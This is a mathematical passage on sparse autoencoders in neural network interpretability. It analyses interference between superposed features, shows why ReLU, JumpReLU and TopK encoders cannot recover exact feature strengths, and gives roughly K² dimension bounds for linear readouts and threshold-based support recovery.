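Without the division by hᵢ, these rows form the matrix Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹, which computes the solution of y = Ds with the smallest sum of squares. That solution multiplies each feature's own contribution by its leverage hᵢ, and dividing by hᵢ restores unit gain. In the three-direction example, every leverage is 2/3. The smallest-norm solution for the activation of (1, 0.4, 0) was (0.53, −0.07, −0.47), and dividing it by 2/3 gives (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), the pre-activations of E = Dᵀ. The tied encoder is therefore the best linear readout for that dictionary, but it still drops the second feature.

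Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when no combination of the other directions can reproduce dᵢ, and then a linear readout can avoid interference completely. It is low when many other directions cover the same part of the space. The leverages always add up to M, because their sum is the trace of G⁻¹DDᵀ, the M-by-M identity. Their mean is therefore M/N, and the total squared interference, Σ 1/hᵢ − N, is smallest when they are all equal. Equal leverage gives exactly the floor. Otherwise, as Borobia and colleagues show, the excess over the floor's total is

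Σ (hᵢ − M/N)² / ((M/N)²hᵢ)

Because hᵢ appears in the denominator, a few features with very low leverage can account for most of the excess.

In an uneven arrangement of three features in a plane, one feature has its own direction and the other two point in opposite directions perpendicular to it. Their leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, respectively. The first feature has no interference and the other two each have a squared interference of 1, for a total of 2, compared with 1.5 for three directions at 120 degrees.

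Reaching the interference floor is weak evidence that a dictionary is good. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random dictionaries, and each had a mean squared interference within 0.05% of the floor under the best readout. The sparse-autoencoder dictionaries they measured all had more. They also point out that several copies of one orthogonal basis reach the floor exactly, although no method can tell a feature from its copy.

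### What a ReLU and a negative bias remove

The observation that a ReLU makes some interference free comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. These small networks compress a code s to Ds and rebuild it as ReLU(DᵀDs + b), which makes each one a tied single-layer threshold encoder trained together with its dictionary. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features. When features are sparse enough, inputs with one active feature dominate. If the features are equally important and the active one has strength 1, the loss summed over the choice of active feature i is

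Σ (1 − ReLU(Cᵢᵢ + bᵢ))² + Σ ReLU(Cⱼᵢ + bⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

The second sum is the penalty for interference. A pair of features adds nothing to it when Cⱼᵢ is negative, or when the bias outweighs a positive Cⱼᵢ.

With several active features, interference also falls on features that are themselves active. Take unit gain, a bias of −β, non-negative strengths and total interference I. The encoder's output is then

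- max(0, I − β) for an inactive feature, which is correct whenever I ≤ β;
- max(0, sᵢ + I − β) for an active feature, which is correct only if I happens to equal β.

Negative interference is harmless to an inactive feature, which only has to stay below the threshold. But it weakens an active feature, whose output becomes zero once the loss reaches its strength sᵢ. The bias that helps keep inactive features below the threshold makes this worse, because it also pushes active features closer to zero.

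A dictionary can avoid the bias if no interference is positive. With E = Dᵀ, this is possible only up to N = 2M, because at most 2M directions in M dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less. Opposite pairs along perpendicular axes reach this limit. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the networks represented two features per dimension, in opposite pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. Positive interference and negative biases appeared once features were sparse enough for denser packing.

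A separately learned E has no such limit. If N feature directions are spread evenly around a cone in three dimensions, then for each one there is a plane through the origin that has that direction on one side and all the others on the other side or on the plane itself. Encoder rows perpendicular to these planes recover any lone feature exactly, however large N is. But the planes pass very close to the directions they isolate, so unit gain requires very long rows. With N = 100, one unit of a feature on the opposite side of the cone lowers the pre-activation by about 1,000, so two features active together would usually push each other's pre-activations below the threshold.

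When five features share a plane, a bias that removes interference also shrinks or erases weak features. The best layout is a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31. To output zero for the neighbours of a lone feature of strength 1 and still report that feature correctly, the encoder needs a gain of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. This correction is exact only at strength 1. A feature of strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as 0. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training involve a similar trade-off, with longer directions compensating for a slight negative bias.

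JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage, but interference on active features still passes through unchanged.

The L1 penalty is another source of shrinkage in trained encoders, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies it as the cause of systematically low feature strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests this by holding fixed the set of features an autoencoder selects and refitting only their strengths. For an autoencoder trained with the penalty, refitting raised strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. For a TopK autoencoder, it did not change the mean strength. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty, but TopK also does not need a negative bias to keep its codes sparse, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the bias.

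### 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions

Take M = 4,096, N = 65,536 and K = 64, and let every active feature have strength 1. The floor is

61,440 / (4,096 × 65,535) ≈ 0.00023

and its square root, the typical size of an off-diagonal entry, is about 0.015. An active feature receives 63 such contributions. If their signs are random, they largely cancel, and the typical total is 0.015 × √63, or about 0.12. If they all have the same sign, it is 0.015 × 63, or about 0.95, which is almost the strength of a real feature. An inactive feature with that much positive interference looks active, and an active one with that much negative interference nearly disappears.

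A better encoder barely changes these figures. For a random dictionary with E = Dᵀ, the typical entry is 1/√M, or 0.0156, and even a perfect readout reduces it by only about 3%. The worst case is higher than 0.95 because entries vary around their typical size. In a random dictionary, the 64 features that overlap most with a given inactive feature would together add about 3.4 to its pre-activation.

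The threshold matters far more than the choice of readout. For a dictionary at the floor and contributions with random signs, the expected squared error over the whole code is as follows:

| Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 64 |
| Linear readout with gain 1/16, the best for squared error | 60 |
| Linear readout with unit gain | 960 |
| Unit gain, with every inactive feature correctly set to zero | 0.92 |

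Interference of 0.12 is small compared with a strength of 1, but a linear readout adds it to all 65,536 features. An ideal threshold leaves it on only 64 of them.

In a ReLU encoder, a bias of −0.5 removes interference up to about four times its typical size. How often interference exceeds that level depends on how features combine. The bias also halves the strength of a lone active feature, from 1 to 0.5. Doubling both the gain and the bias restores the strength to 1 but doubles the typical error on an active feature from 0.12 to 0.24. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 keeps that error at 0.12.

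These figures treat every pair of features alike, but only features that are active together can disturb each other's strengths. Suppose the 65,536 features form 16 groups of 4,096, each group forms its own perpendicular basis, and only one group is ever active at a time. This dictionary is exactly at the floor, yet its active features don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar arrangement emerge when they trained a network to represent two groups of ten features in ten dimensions. Features within each group tended to be active together, and the network made their directions nearly perpendicular.

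## Why exact strengths cannot be recovered

When two features are active together, interference from one changes the pre-activation of the other, and no threshold can separate this from a change in its strength. In a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, O'Neill and colleagues proved that if features outnumber dimensions and any two can be active together, a ReLU encoder with one linear map gets at least one code wrong, whatever its weights.

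### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has four conditions:

- There are more features than dimensions, so N > M.
- Codes can have up to K active features, with K at least 2.
- The dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property.
- M is at least K log(N/K).

Under these conditions, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the encoder has a non-zero amortization gap. Their proof uses the encoder ReLU(Ey), which has no bias, and "gap" means that this encoder returns the wrong strengths for at least one permitted code. A gap in this sense is different from an excess in the sparse-coding objective Q.

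For non-negative strengths, the proof has three steps.

1. **Single features.** Let feature i be active alone at strength 1. The pre-activations are then column i of C. The output must be 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature j, so Cᵢᵢ = 1 and Cⱼᵢ ≤ 0.
2. **Pairs.** Let features i and j both be active at strength 1. The pre-activation of feature i is Cᵢᵢ + Cᵢⱼ = 1 + Cᵢⱼ. ReLU returns 1 only if this sum is exactly 1, so Cᵢⱼ = 0. The same argument for feature j gives Cⱼᵢ = 0.
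3. **Rank.** Since any pair can occur, every off-diagonal entry is zero and C is the N-by-N identity matrix, which has rank N. But C = ED has rank at most M, which is less than N.

The first step still allows negative interference, which ReLU removes from inactive features. The second step rules it out, because the same entry of C also affects an active feature.

The proof uses only N(N + 1)/2 codes, namely each feature alone and each pair of features, all at strength 1. Every encoder fails on at least one of them. O'Neill and colleagues add that the argument still works if the limit is on the total absolute strength instead of the number of active features, because any pair stays within that limit if both features are weak enough.

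### The proof on three directions

In the three-direction example, the codes place these requirements on the first row of C:

| Code s | Correct output for feature 1 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | C₁₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | C₁₂ ≤ 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | C₁₃ ≤ 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | C₁₁ + C₁₂ = 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | C₁₁ + C₁₃ = 1 |

Together, these requirements force the row to be (1, 0, 0). No encoder E can produce this row, because the three directions add up to zero, so every row of C must also add up to zero. The encoder E = Dᵀ has the row (1, −1/2, −1/2), which meets the first three requirements and misses the last two by half a unit each.

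The conflict is also visible in the activations themselves. Adding the activations of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) gives

(d₁ + d₂) + (d₁ + d₃) = d₁,

which is the activation of (1, 0, 0). Without a bias, the pre-activations of feature 1 for the two pairs must therefore add up to its pre-activation when it is alone. The correct values would be 1, 1 and 1. The best compromise is a gain of 4/3, which returns 4/3 for the lone feature and 2/3 for each member of a pair. Its largest error on these codes is 1/3, and no other choice of E does better: if every error were at most ε, the two pair values would add up to at least 2 − 2ε and the lone value would be at most 1 + ε, so ε cannot be below 1/3.

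The activation still determines the code, and a short calculation recovers it from the same pre-activations. With E = Dᵀ, each pᵢ equals 1.5sᵢ minus half the total strength. At least one feature is inactive, and its pre-activation is just minus half the total, which makes it the smallest of the three. Therefore

sᵢ = (pᵢ − the smallest pre-activation) / 1.5

For the code (1, 0.4, 0), the pre-activations are (0.8, −0.1, −0.7). Subtracting the smallest value, −0.7, from each gives (1.5, 0.6, 0), and dividing by 1.5 recovers the code. Finding the smallest value requires comparing features, but a ReLU encoder thresholds each pre-activation separately. A network with more layers could make the comparison. O'Neill and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to iterative or multi-layer encoders.

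### Signed strengths

O'Neill and colleagues require the strengths only up to sign, so the correct output for a signed code s is |s|. They reason that flipping the signs of both a feature's direction and its strength leaves the activation unchanged. However, that ambiguity allows only one choice of sign per feature for the whole dataset, whereas |s| discards the sign separately on every input.

A ReLU encoder cannot meet this requirement even for one feature in one dimension. Strength 1 requires Cᵢᵢ = 1 and strength −1 requires −Cᵢᵢ = 1, which cannot both hold. The theorem is therefore true for signed codes with or without superposition.

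The published proof fixes one sign for each feature instead of using this shortcut. It uses only single features and pairs with those signs, so it also covers non-negative codes. The non-negative case is more informative because a ReLU encoder can output only non-negative strengths.

A two-sided threshold passes large negative pre-activations as well as large positive ones. This removes the conflict between 1 and −1, but not the conflict between single features and pairs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an activation of this kind for anticorrelated features.

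### Why two features must be able to occur together

If only one feature is ever active, the second step of the proof no longer applies. The remaining conditions are Cᵢᵢ = 1 and Cⱼᵢ ≤ 0, which a low-rank matrix can satisfy. The three-direction example does so with rank 2, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ReLU then recovers a lone feature exactly at every strength. With a separately learned encoder, the cone of directions described earlier achieves this for any number of features in three dimensions.

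K ≥ 2 alone does not rule out exact recovery. The proof also assumes that any two features can occur together, but real features can exclude each other, as "the text is entirely in English" and "the text is entirely in French" do. Suppose a dictionary consists of M opposite pairs along perpendicular axes, so that N = 2M, and opposite features are never active together. Then E = Dᵀ with ReLU recovers every such non-negative code exactly, even with M features active. An active feature receives no interference, and its inactive opposite receives only negative interference, which ReLU removes.

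The proof can be adapted to such cases. If a set has more than M features and any two of them can occur together, the rows and columns of C for those features would have to form an identity matrix of rank above M, which is a contradiction. In the dictionary of opposite pairs, the largest set in which any two features can occur together has exactly M features, so this contradiction does not arise.

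### What the condition on M contributes

The proof does not use restricted isometry or M ≥ K log(N/K). These conditions ensure that some other method could recover the code from the activation. Without them, the encoder might fail only because the activation does not contain enough information.

The condition on M does not ensure this by itself. Shi and colleagues analyse two binary features that share one dimension, with y = s₁ − s₂. Here N = 2, M = 1 and K = 2, so K log(N/K) is zero and M exceeds it. Yet (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give y = 0, so no decoder can tell them apart. Increasing M doesn't necessarily help, because if two features have the same direction, a decoder can recover only the sum of their strengths.

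A spark above 2K guarantees uniqueness. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes this condition in its study of when sparse variables can be recovered from a network's representations. A restricted isometry constant below 1 for sets of 2K features would also guarantee uniqueness, but O'Neill and colleagues do not specify the set size or the constant.

The three-direction example therefore illustrates the theorem properly only with non-negative strengths, since its signed codes are not unique.

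### Biases and other activation functions

O'Neill and colleagues state without proof that their theorem generalizes to encoders with biases. Klindt and colleagues give the result for an encoder with a bias, citing the original theorem. The following derivation, which is from neither paper, covers biases and any activation function that acts on each feature separately.

Let the output for feature i be φᵢ(pᵢ), where φᵢ can be any function of a single number. Assume that any two features can be active together and that their strengths can take every value in some interval. Suppose the encoder recovers all these codes exactly.

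1. Let only features i and j be active, and vary sᵢ while keeping sⱼ fixed. The correct output for feature i changes, so its pre-activation must change as well. Therefore Cᵢᵢ is not zero.
2. Suppose Cᵢⱼ is not zero. Raise sⱼ by a small amount δ, which changes pᵢ by Cᵢⱼδ. Then change sᵢ by −Cᵢⱼδ/Cᵢᵢ, which returns pᵢ to its original value. The two codes have the same pᵢ but different values of sᵢ, so φᵢ would have to take two values at one point. This is impossible, so Cᵢⱼ = 0.
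3. C is therefore diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal. It has rank N, which again contradicts the limit of M.

The bias does not change this, because it adds the same amount to pᵢ for both codes. In the three-direction example with E = Dᵀ, the codes (0.8, 0.4, 0) and (0.9, 0.6, 0) both give feature 1 a pre-activation of 0.6. An exact encoder would have to output 0.8 for the first code and 0.9 for the second from that same pre-activation.

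The derivation covers ReLU with a bias, JumpReLU, two-sided thresholds and any curve fitted to the data. It also covers BatchTopK encoders that use a fixed threshold after training, and gated encoders whose gate and strength share the same weights. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* notes that all these designs compute each output from a single projection of the input.

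Exact recovery is impossible even when the interval is very narrow, but the result then matters little in practice. If every active strength lies between 0.8 and 1, an encoder that finds the right support and outputs 0.9 for each active entry is never wrong by more than 0.1.

### TopK and other selection rules

TopK needs a separate argument because its output for one feature depends on the pre-activations of the others. TopK can keep feature 1 for one code and drop it for another, even when feature 1 has the same pre-activation in both.

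Once TopK selects a feature, however, it passes the pre-activation through unchanged. Let features i and j be active at strengths a and c. Exact recovery requires TopK to select both, and the output for feature i must satisfy

Cᵢᵢa + Cᵢⱼc + bᵢ = a

If a and c can vary independently, this holds for all their values only when Cᵢᵢ = 1, Cᵢⱼ = 0 and bᵢ = 0. C must again be the identity, which is impossible because its rank is too low. Without a bias, considering features of strength 1 is enough to prove this, because single features and pairs then give the same equations as in the original proof.

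A fixed linear readout cannot provide the right strengths for every support, however the encoder selects features. This limit applies equally to a gated encoder with separate weights for its gate, and even to an encoder that always knew the correct support.

A least-squares refit avoids the problem because it uses a different linear map for each support. In the three-direction example, TopK with E = Dᵀ and k = 2, followed by a refit, recovers every permitted code. When two features are active, the inactive one always has the smallest pre-activation, so TopK selects the right two, however weak one of them is. When only one is active, TopK also selects an inactive feature, but the refit gives the inactive feature a strength of zero.

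Without a refit, the extra selection causes an error because TopK keeps a feature with a negative pre-activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes its encoder with ReLU before TopK, which sets such negative values to zero. In the three-direction example, this encoder recovers lone features correctly but deletes the weaker feature of (1, 0.4, 0), whose pre-activation is −0.1.

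### Binary codes and step functions

The derivation for general activation functions requires strengths that vary. If every strength is 0 or 1, the encoder only has to decide whether a feature is present, and a step function can ignore moderate interference. In the three-direction example with E = Dᵀ, the possible pre-activations are:

| Feature | Pre-activation |
|---|---|
| Active alone | 1 |
| Active with one other feature | 0.5 |
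| Inactive | 0, −0.5 or −1 |

A step function recovers all seven permitted binary codes, including the empty one, if it outputs 1 for activations above a threshold of 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The margin on either side of the threshold is also 0.25, so noise that shifts an activation by less than that does not change the result.

This exception does not apply to ReLU or JumpReLU, because their output for an active feature depends on its exact pre-activation. Returning 1 for feature i both when it is active alone and when feature j is also active requires Cᵢᵢ + bᵢ = 1 and Cᵢⱼ = 0. When only feature j is active, the pre-activation of feature i is bᵢ, which must not exceed the threshold because the output must be 0. The threshold must be below 1, since an active feature has pre-activation 1. Therefore Cᵢᵢ = 1 − bᵢ is positive, and C is again diagonal with rank N. These encoders can still identify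 the support of a binary code, as ReLU with E = Dᵀ does in the example.

With unbounded noise, no decoder can recover every binary code, so the natural target is the probability that a feature is active given y. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* assumes independent binary features and Gaussian noise. It proves that if the direction of feature i is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no single projection of y followed by a function of one number gives the exact probability that feature i is active for every y.

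The case of two features shows why. The log-odds of feature 1 are the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. With noise of unit variance, they increase fastest in the direction

d₁ + (r₁ − r₀)d₂

where r₁ is the probability that feature 2 is active given y if feature 1 is present, and r₀ is the same probability if feature 1 is absent. When y leaves little doubt about feature 2, r₁ and r₀ are nearly equal, and the direction is close to d₁. When feature 2 is uncertain and the directions overlap, r₁ and r₀ differ, and the direction tilts. A function of a single projection always changes along the same line, so it cannot follow this tilt.

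The paper illustrates the problem with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence of rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely, but how much less likely depends on the other evidence. A single projection gives the roof the same weight whatever the other evidence is, so it cannot reproduce this effect exactly.

The paper describes its result as a generalization of the theorem by O'Neill and colleagues. It covers more activation functions, but it concerns exact probabilities under noise rather than exact strengths. Neither result rules out accurate detection, since an encoder that assigns a probability of 0.97 where the correct value is 0.99 can still make the right decision.

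### Size, frequency and support

The theorem gives no lower limit on the size of the error. Under its definition, recovering a strength of 0.999 instead of 1 is a failure, just as missing the feature is. For the GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions, the typical off-diagonal entry of C at the interference floor is about 0.035 in magnitude. If only two features are active, both with strength 1, each would therefore typically come out at about 0.965 or 1.035. This is not exact recovery, but the error may not matter to someone interpreting the network.

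It also gives no useful estimate of how often errors occur. A ReLU encoder's output changes continuously with the code, so an error on one code implies errors on similar codes with the same support. If such codes have positive probability, the average error is above zero, but it could be tiny.

A counting argument, which O'Neill and colleagues do not make, shows how many pairs must fail. Suppose a ReLU encoder without a bias recovers every lone feature. It recovers a pair at strength 1 only if both of the pair's off-diagonal entries in C are zero. No set of M + 1 features can have this property for all its pairs, because that part of C would be an identity matrix of rank M + 1. Turán's theorem, which limits the number of connections in a network that has no fully connected group of a given size, then implies that at least

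N(N − M) / (2M)

pairs fail. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, this is 177,408 of about 143 million pairs, or roughly one in 800. In most dictionaries far more pairs would fail, because hardly any off-diagonal entries are exactly zero, but most of the errors could be small.

Reconstruction error, which the theorem does not address, is a poor guide to whether a code is right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that when activations all lie on one line in three or more dimensions, and k is at least 2, infinitely many TopK autoencoders reconstruct them perfectly. One way is to use two directions tilted equally to either side of the line, so that their sideways parts cancel. The active directions in one such autoencoder can be almost perpendicular to those in another.

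The theorem also does not cover errors in a learned dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* replaced the encoder with per-input inference on the same learned dictionary, but this did not close the gap to a method that learned its own dictionary. Poor recovery in practice therefore does not by itself show that the encoder is the main cause.

An encoder can recover the right support even when its strengths are wrong, as TopK does for every active pair in the three-direction example. Encoders with a separate threshold for each feature are more limited if strengths can be arbitrarily small. As sᵢ approaches zero with feature j active, the pre-activation of feature i approaches Cᵢⱼsⱼ + bᵢ. If this limit were below the threshold, the encoder would miss feature i when it is weak, and if it were above the threshold, the encoder would activate feature i when it is absent. The limit must therefore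 equal the threshold for every value of sⱼ, which again requires Cᵢⱼ = 0.

Requiring a minimum strength removes this obstacle because it leaves a gap between the pre-activations of active and inactive features. In the three-direction example, if all active strengths lie between 0.6 and 1, an active feature's pre-activation under E = Dᵀ is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An inactive feature's pre-activation is at most 0, so any threshold between 0 and 0.1 identifies the support of every permitted code.

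## Guarantees for every combination of features

The proofs against exact recovery leave open how well an encoder can do if small errors are allowed. A weaker goal is to estimate every strength to within ε for every code with at most K active features, including the combination whose interference adds up worst. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout needs M to grow roughly as K² to meet this goal, whereas L1 minimization recovers the strengths exactly with about K log(N/K) dimensions.

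The problem is to find the smallest M at which the linear readout Cs meets this tolerance for some dictionary D and some encoder matrix E, when strengths lie between −1 and 1. Because D and E can both be chosen freely, the answer describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find.

The error on feature i is row i of C − I times s, where I is the identity matrix. The worst code gives strength 1 or −1 to the K features whose entries in that row have the largest absolute values, with signs that make their contributions add. The guarantee therefore holds exactly when the K largest absolute values in every row of C − I add up to less than ε.

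### Nearly perpendicular directions are enough

When E = Dᵀ, the total interference is at most K times the coherence, so finding N directions in M dimensions with coherence below ε/K is enough to keep the interference below ε.

Random directions achieve this if M is large enough. Let a coin flip set each entry of D to 1/√M or −1/√M. The inner product of two columns is then an average of M random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−Mμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of columns, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below N² exp(−Mμ²/2). Once M reaches 4 ln N/μ², this is below 1, and a suitable dictionary must exist. Setting μ = ε/K gives

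M = 4K² ln N / ε²

*On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) contains the same estimate in another form. Random sign vectors yield a matrix of rank M whose entries each differ from those of the N-by-N identity by at most 2√(ln N/M).

For fixed K and ε, the number of features can grow exponentially with M, which Garg and colleagues regard as theoretical support for superposition. However, the exponent, Mε²/(4K²), falls quickly as K rises. With M = 4,096 and ε = 1/2, the formula allows about two trillion features for K = 3, 28,000 for K = 5, and only 12 for K = 10, far fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions in the space.

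Structured dictionaries do better. The finite-field dictionary of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner has inner products of at most 1/32 for the same M, so it meets a tolerance of 1/2 with 16.8 million directions and up to 15 active features.

### Why roughly K² dimensions are necessary

The lower bound of Garg and colleagues nearly matches their upper bound. For some constant c that depends on ε,

M ≥ c · (K²/log K) · log(N/K), provided that ε > √5 · K^(3/2)/√N.

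The proof works with C rather than showing that some feature directions must overlap, because a separately learned encoder can work even when the directions nearly coincide. A single large off-diagonal entry of C would not give a contradiction at this M, so the goal is to find a row with many moderately large entries of the same sign.

Suppose that D and E meet the tolerance for some ε below 1.

1. **Gains.** A lone feature of strength 1 must come out within ε of 1, so every diagonal entry of C is above 1 − ε.
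2. **What a row may contain.** If K features other than i are active at strength 1, their total interference on feature i must be below ε. Row i therefore cannot contain K off-diagonal entries of one sign that all exceed ε/K in absolute value. Nor can it contain 2K such entries of mixed sign, because at least K of them would share a sign.
3. **Alon's rank bound.** Take an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η in absolute value, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Its rank is at least a constant times log n/(η² log(1/η)).
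4. **Every large submatrix.** Choose any r = N/(4K + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns of C. This smaller matrix still has rank at most M. Dividing its rows by their gains produces ones on the diagonal, so Alon's bound applies. If M is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/K. Any r features therefore include a pair in which one interferes with the other by more than ε/K.
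5. **Turán's theorem.** Connect every such pair of features. No group of r features is free of connections, so Turán's theorem gives at least N²/(2r) − N/2 connections. With r = N/(4K + 1), this equals 2KN.
6. **The overloaded row.** Each connection corresponds to at least one large entry of C. C has N rows, so some row has at least 2K large entries, which step 2 rules out.

A small share of interfering pairs is enough for the contradiction. For N = 1,000,000 and K = 100, 2KN is 200 million pairs, or one in every 2,500.

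Both logarithms come from the third step. Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* starts from the familiar fact that a matrix has full rank if the absolute value of each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. His bound requires each diagonal entry to be much larger than every other entry individually, which is a far weaker condition when the rows are long.

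The proof extends the trace-and-rank argument for the interference floor. It raises every entry of the matrix to the power p, which leaves the diagonal at 1 and shrinks the other entries to at most ηᵖ. If p is about ln n/(2 ln(1/η)), those entries are at most 1/√n, so the new matrix has rank at least n/2 by the trace argument. But raising the entries of a rank-M matrix to the power p gives a matrix of rank at most the binomial coefficient "M + p − 1 choose p", which can reach n/2 only if M is at least about p/(eη²), where e ≈ 2.718. Substituting for p gives a bound proportional to log n/(η² log(1/η)). When η is close to ε/K, the factor 1/η² gives the K², and log(1/η) gives the log K in the denominator.

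### An explicit bound from the interference floor

The interference floor alone already gives the K² growth, without the logarithms but with explicit constants. Garg and colleagues do not use this route.

When feature i is active together with the K − 1 features that interfere with it most, the error is |Cᵢᵢ − 1| plus the K − 1 largest off-diagonal entries of row i in absolute value. For any ε below 1, if this error is less than ε, the absolute values of these off-diagonal entries add up to less than ε − |Cᵢᵢ − 1|. They still add up to less than ε after division by the gain Cᵢᵢ.

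This limits the sum of squares of the whole row. If N − 1 is at least (K − 1)², the sum of squares is largest when all N − 1 off-diagonal entries are equal, each at ε/(K − 1). The mean squared interference must therefore be below ε²/(K − 1)². It also cannot be below the floor of (N − M)/(M(N − 1)), so

(K − 1)² < ε² · M(N − 1)/(N − M)

When N is much larger than M, this means M must exceed about (K − 1)²/ε². The bound of Garg and colleagues is larger by a factor of order log(N/K)/log K, which matters when N is enormous compared with K.

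### A million features with a hundred active

For N = 1,000,000 and K = 100, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives figures of about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for a linear readout. The second figure is (K²/ln K) ln(N/K), again with the unknown constant set to one, and is far larger than a typical hidden size of 4,096.

The linear figure is also weak because the theorem of Garg and colleagues implies nothing useful at this size. With these numbers, its condition becomes ε > 2.24. Strengths are at most 1, so an encoder that always outputs zero would meet that tolerance. For K = 100 and ε = 1/2, the theorem requires more than 20 million features. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they are mainly interested in K of order log N, but log N is only about 14 here.

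The explicit bound does apply. It requires about 37,700 dimensions for ε = 1/2, almost twice the figure in the illustration, and about 495,000 for ε = 0.1. It requires 20,000 at a tolerance of about 0.69.

The formula for random directions gives no useful upper limit, because 4K² ln N/ε² is about 2.2 million for ε = 1/2, more than one dimension per feature. A structured dictionary needs far fewer dimensions. One such dictionary has a vector for each polynomial of degree at most 2 with coefficients modulo the prime 401. Each vector has 401 blocks of 401 entries, and block x of the vector for polynomial f has 1/√401 at position f(x) and zeros elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree for at most two values of x, so the inner product of their vectors is at most 2/401. This gives 64 million directions in 160,801 dimensions, and the interference from 100 active features is at most 200/401, just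 under 1/2. The smallest sufficient M for ε = 1/2 therefore lies between about 37,700 and 160,801.

The paper's conclusion about a hidden size of 4,096 is still correct for guarantees that cover every code. For any tolerance below 1, the explicit bound requires more than 9,700 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, no linear readout has a lower worst-case error than an encoder that always outputs zero.

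### Binary features, biases and activation functions

These bounds concern a linear readout, but a sparse autoencoder's encoder also has a bias and a threshold. Garg and colleagues therefore also consider support recovery for binary features, with a fixed threshold tᵢ for each feature i. They prove that M must still be of order (K²/log K) log(N/K) for the thresholds to work for every code with at most K active features.

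The proof resembles the earlier one. Scaling a row of E and its threshold by the same positive factor doesn't change the encoder's output, so we can set every gain to 1. The threshold tᵢ must then be at least 0, because the empty code gives a pre-activation of 0 and feature i must be off, and less than 1, because feature i alone gives a pre-activation of 1 and must be on. If M is too small, some row i has 2K off-diagonal entries above 1/K in absolute value, and at least K of them share a sign. If these are positive, K other features can raise the pre-activation of feature i above 1 while it is inactive, so the encoder wrongly marks it as active.

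The published proof spells out only this positive case. The negative case needs a slightly higher cut-off of 1/(K − 1). When feature i is active together with K − 1 features that interfere negatively with it, its pre-activation can then fall to 0 or below, so the encoder misses it. The higher cut-off does not change the order of the bound.

The theorem does not assume a margin around the threshold, so an active feature's pre-activation may exceed tᵢ by an arbitrarily small amount. The necessary separation comes from the strengths, which are either 0 or 1.

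The bound covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, as well as the gate of a gated encoder. A bias only moves the threshold, and an increasing activation function keeps pre-activations in the same order. If the function's output is positive exactly for active features, every active pre-activation must be higher than every inactive one, and a fixed threshold can separate them. The bound doesn't cover TopK, which has no fixed threshold.

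Garg and colleagues state the binary theorem for K < √N, but applying Alon's bound to submatrices of N/(4K + 1) features requires N to be above roughly 4K³. When N is between K² and roughly 4K³, log(N/K)/log K is at most a small constant, so the theorem's bound is at most a constant multiple of K². The interference floor is enough to prove a bound of that size for binary features too.

### Testing a given dictionary

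A trained dictionary may be much worse than the best one, and some of its features may be easier to detect than others. Borobia and colleagues test each feature separately by asking whether, for a given K, any encoder row and threshold can detect feature i in every permitted code.

An activation is an active state of feature i if it comes from a permitted code in which feature i is active, and an inactive state otherwise. An encoder row and a threshold define a plane in activation space (a hyperplane if M is above 3), and the active states must all lie on one side of it and the inactive states on the other. If a set of points lies on one side of a plane, so do all weighted averages of those points, which make up the set's convex hull. A threshold can therefore work only if the hulls of the active and inactive states share no point. For binary codes, this condition is also sufficient, because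 a plane can always separate two disjoint hulls of finitely many points.

The test therefore looks for a collision, a point that belongs to both hulls. Averages of binary codes with at most K active features can have any entries between 0 and 1 that add up to at most K. A collision therefore has the form

dᵢ + Σ uⱼdⱼ = Σ wⱼdⱼ, with both sums over the features j other than i.

All weights lie between 0 and 1. The uⱼ add up to at most K − 1, since feature i is already active on the left, and the wⱼ add up to at most K. Writing vⱼ = wⱼ − uⱼ turns the search into an optimization problem:

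κᵢ = the minimum over v of max(Σ vⱼ⁺, 1 + Σ vⱼ⁻), subject to Σ vⱼdⱼ = dᵢ and |vⱼ| ≤ 1 for all j

Here vⱼ⁺ is the positive part of vⱼ, and vⱼ⁻ is the size of its negative part. The value κᵢ is the smallest K, possibly fractional, at which a collision occurs. A single threshold therefore detects feature i in every permitted code exactly when K is below κᵢ. If no v meets the conditions, κᵢ is infinite, and a threshold works for every K.

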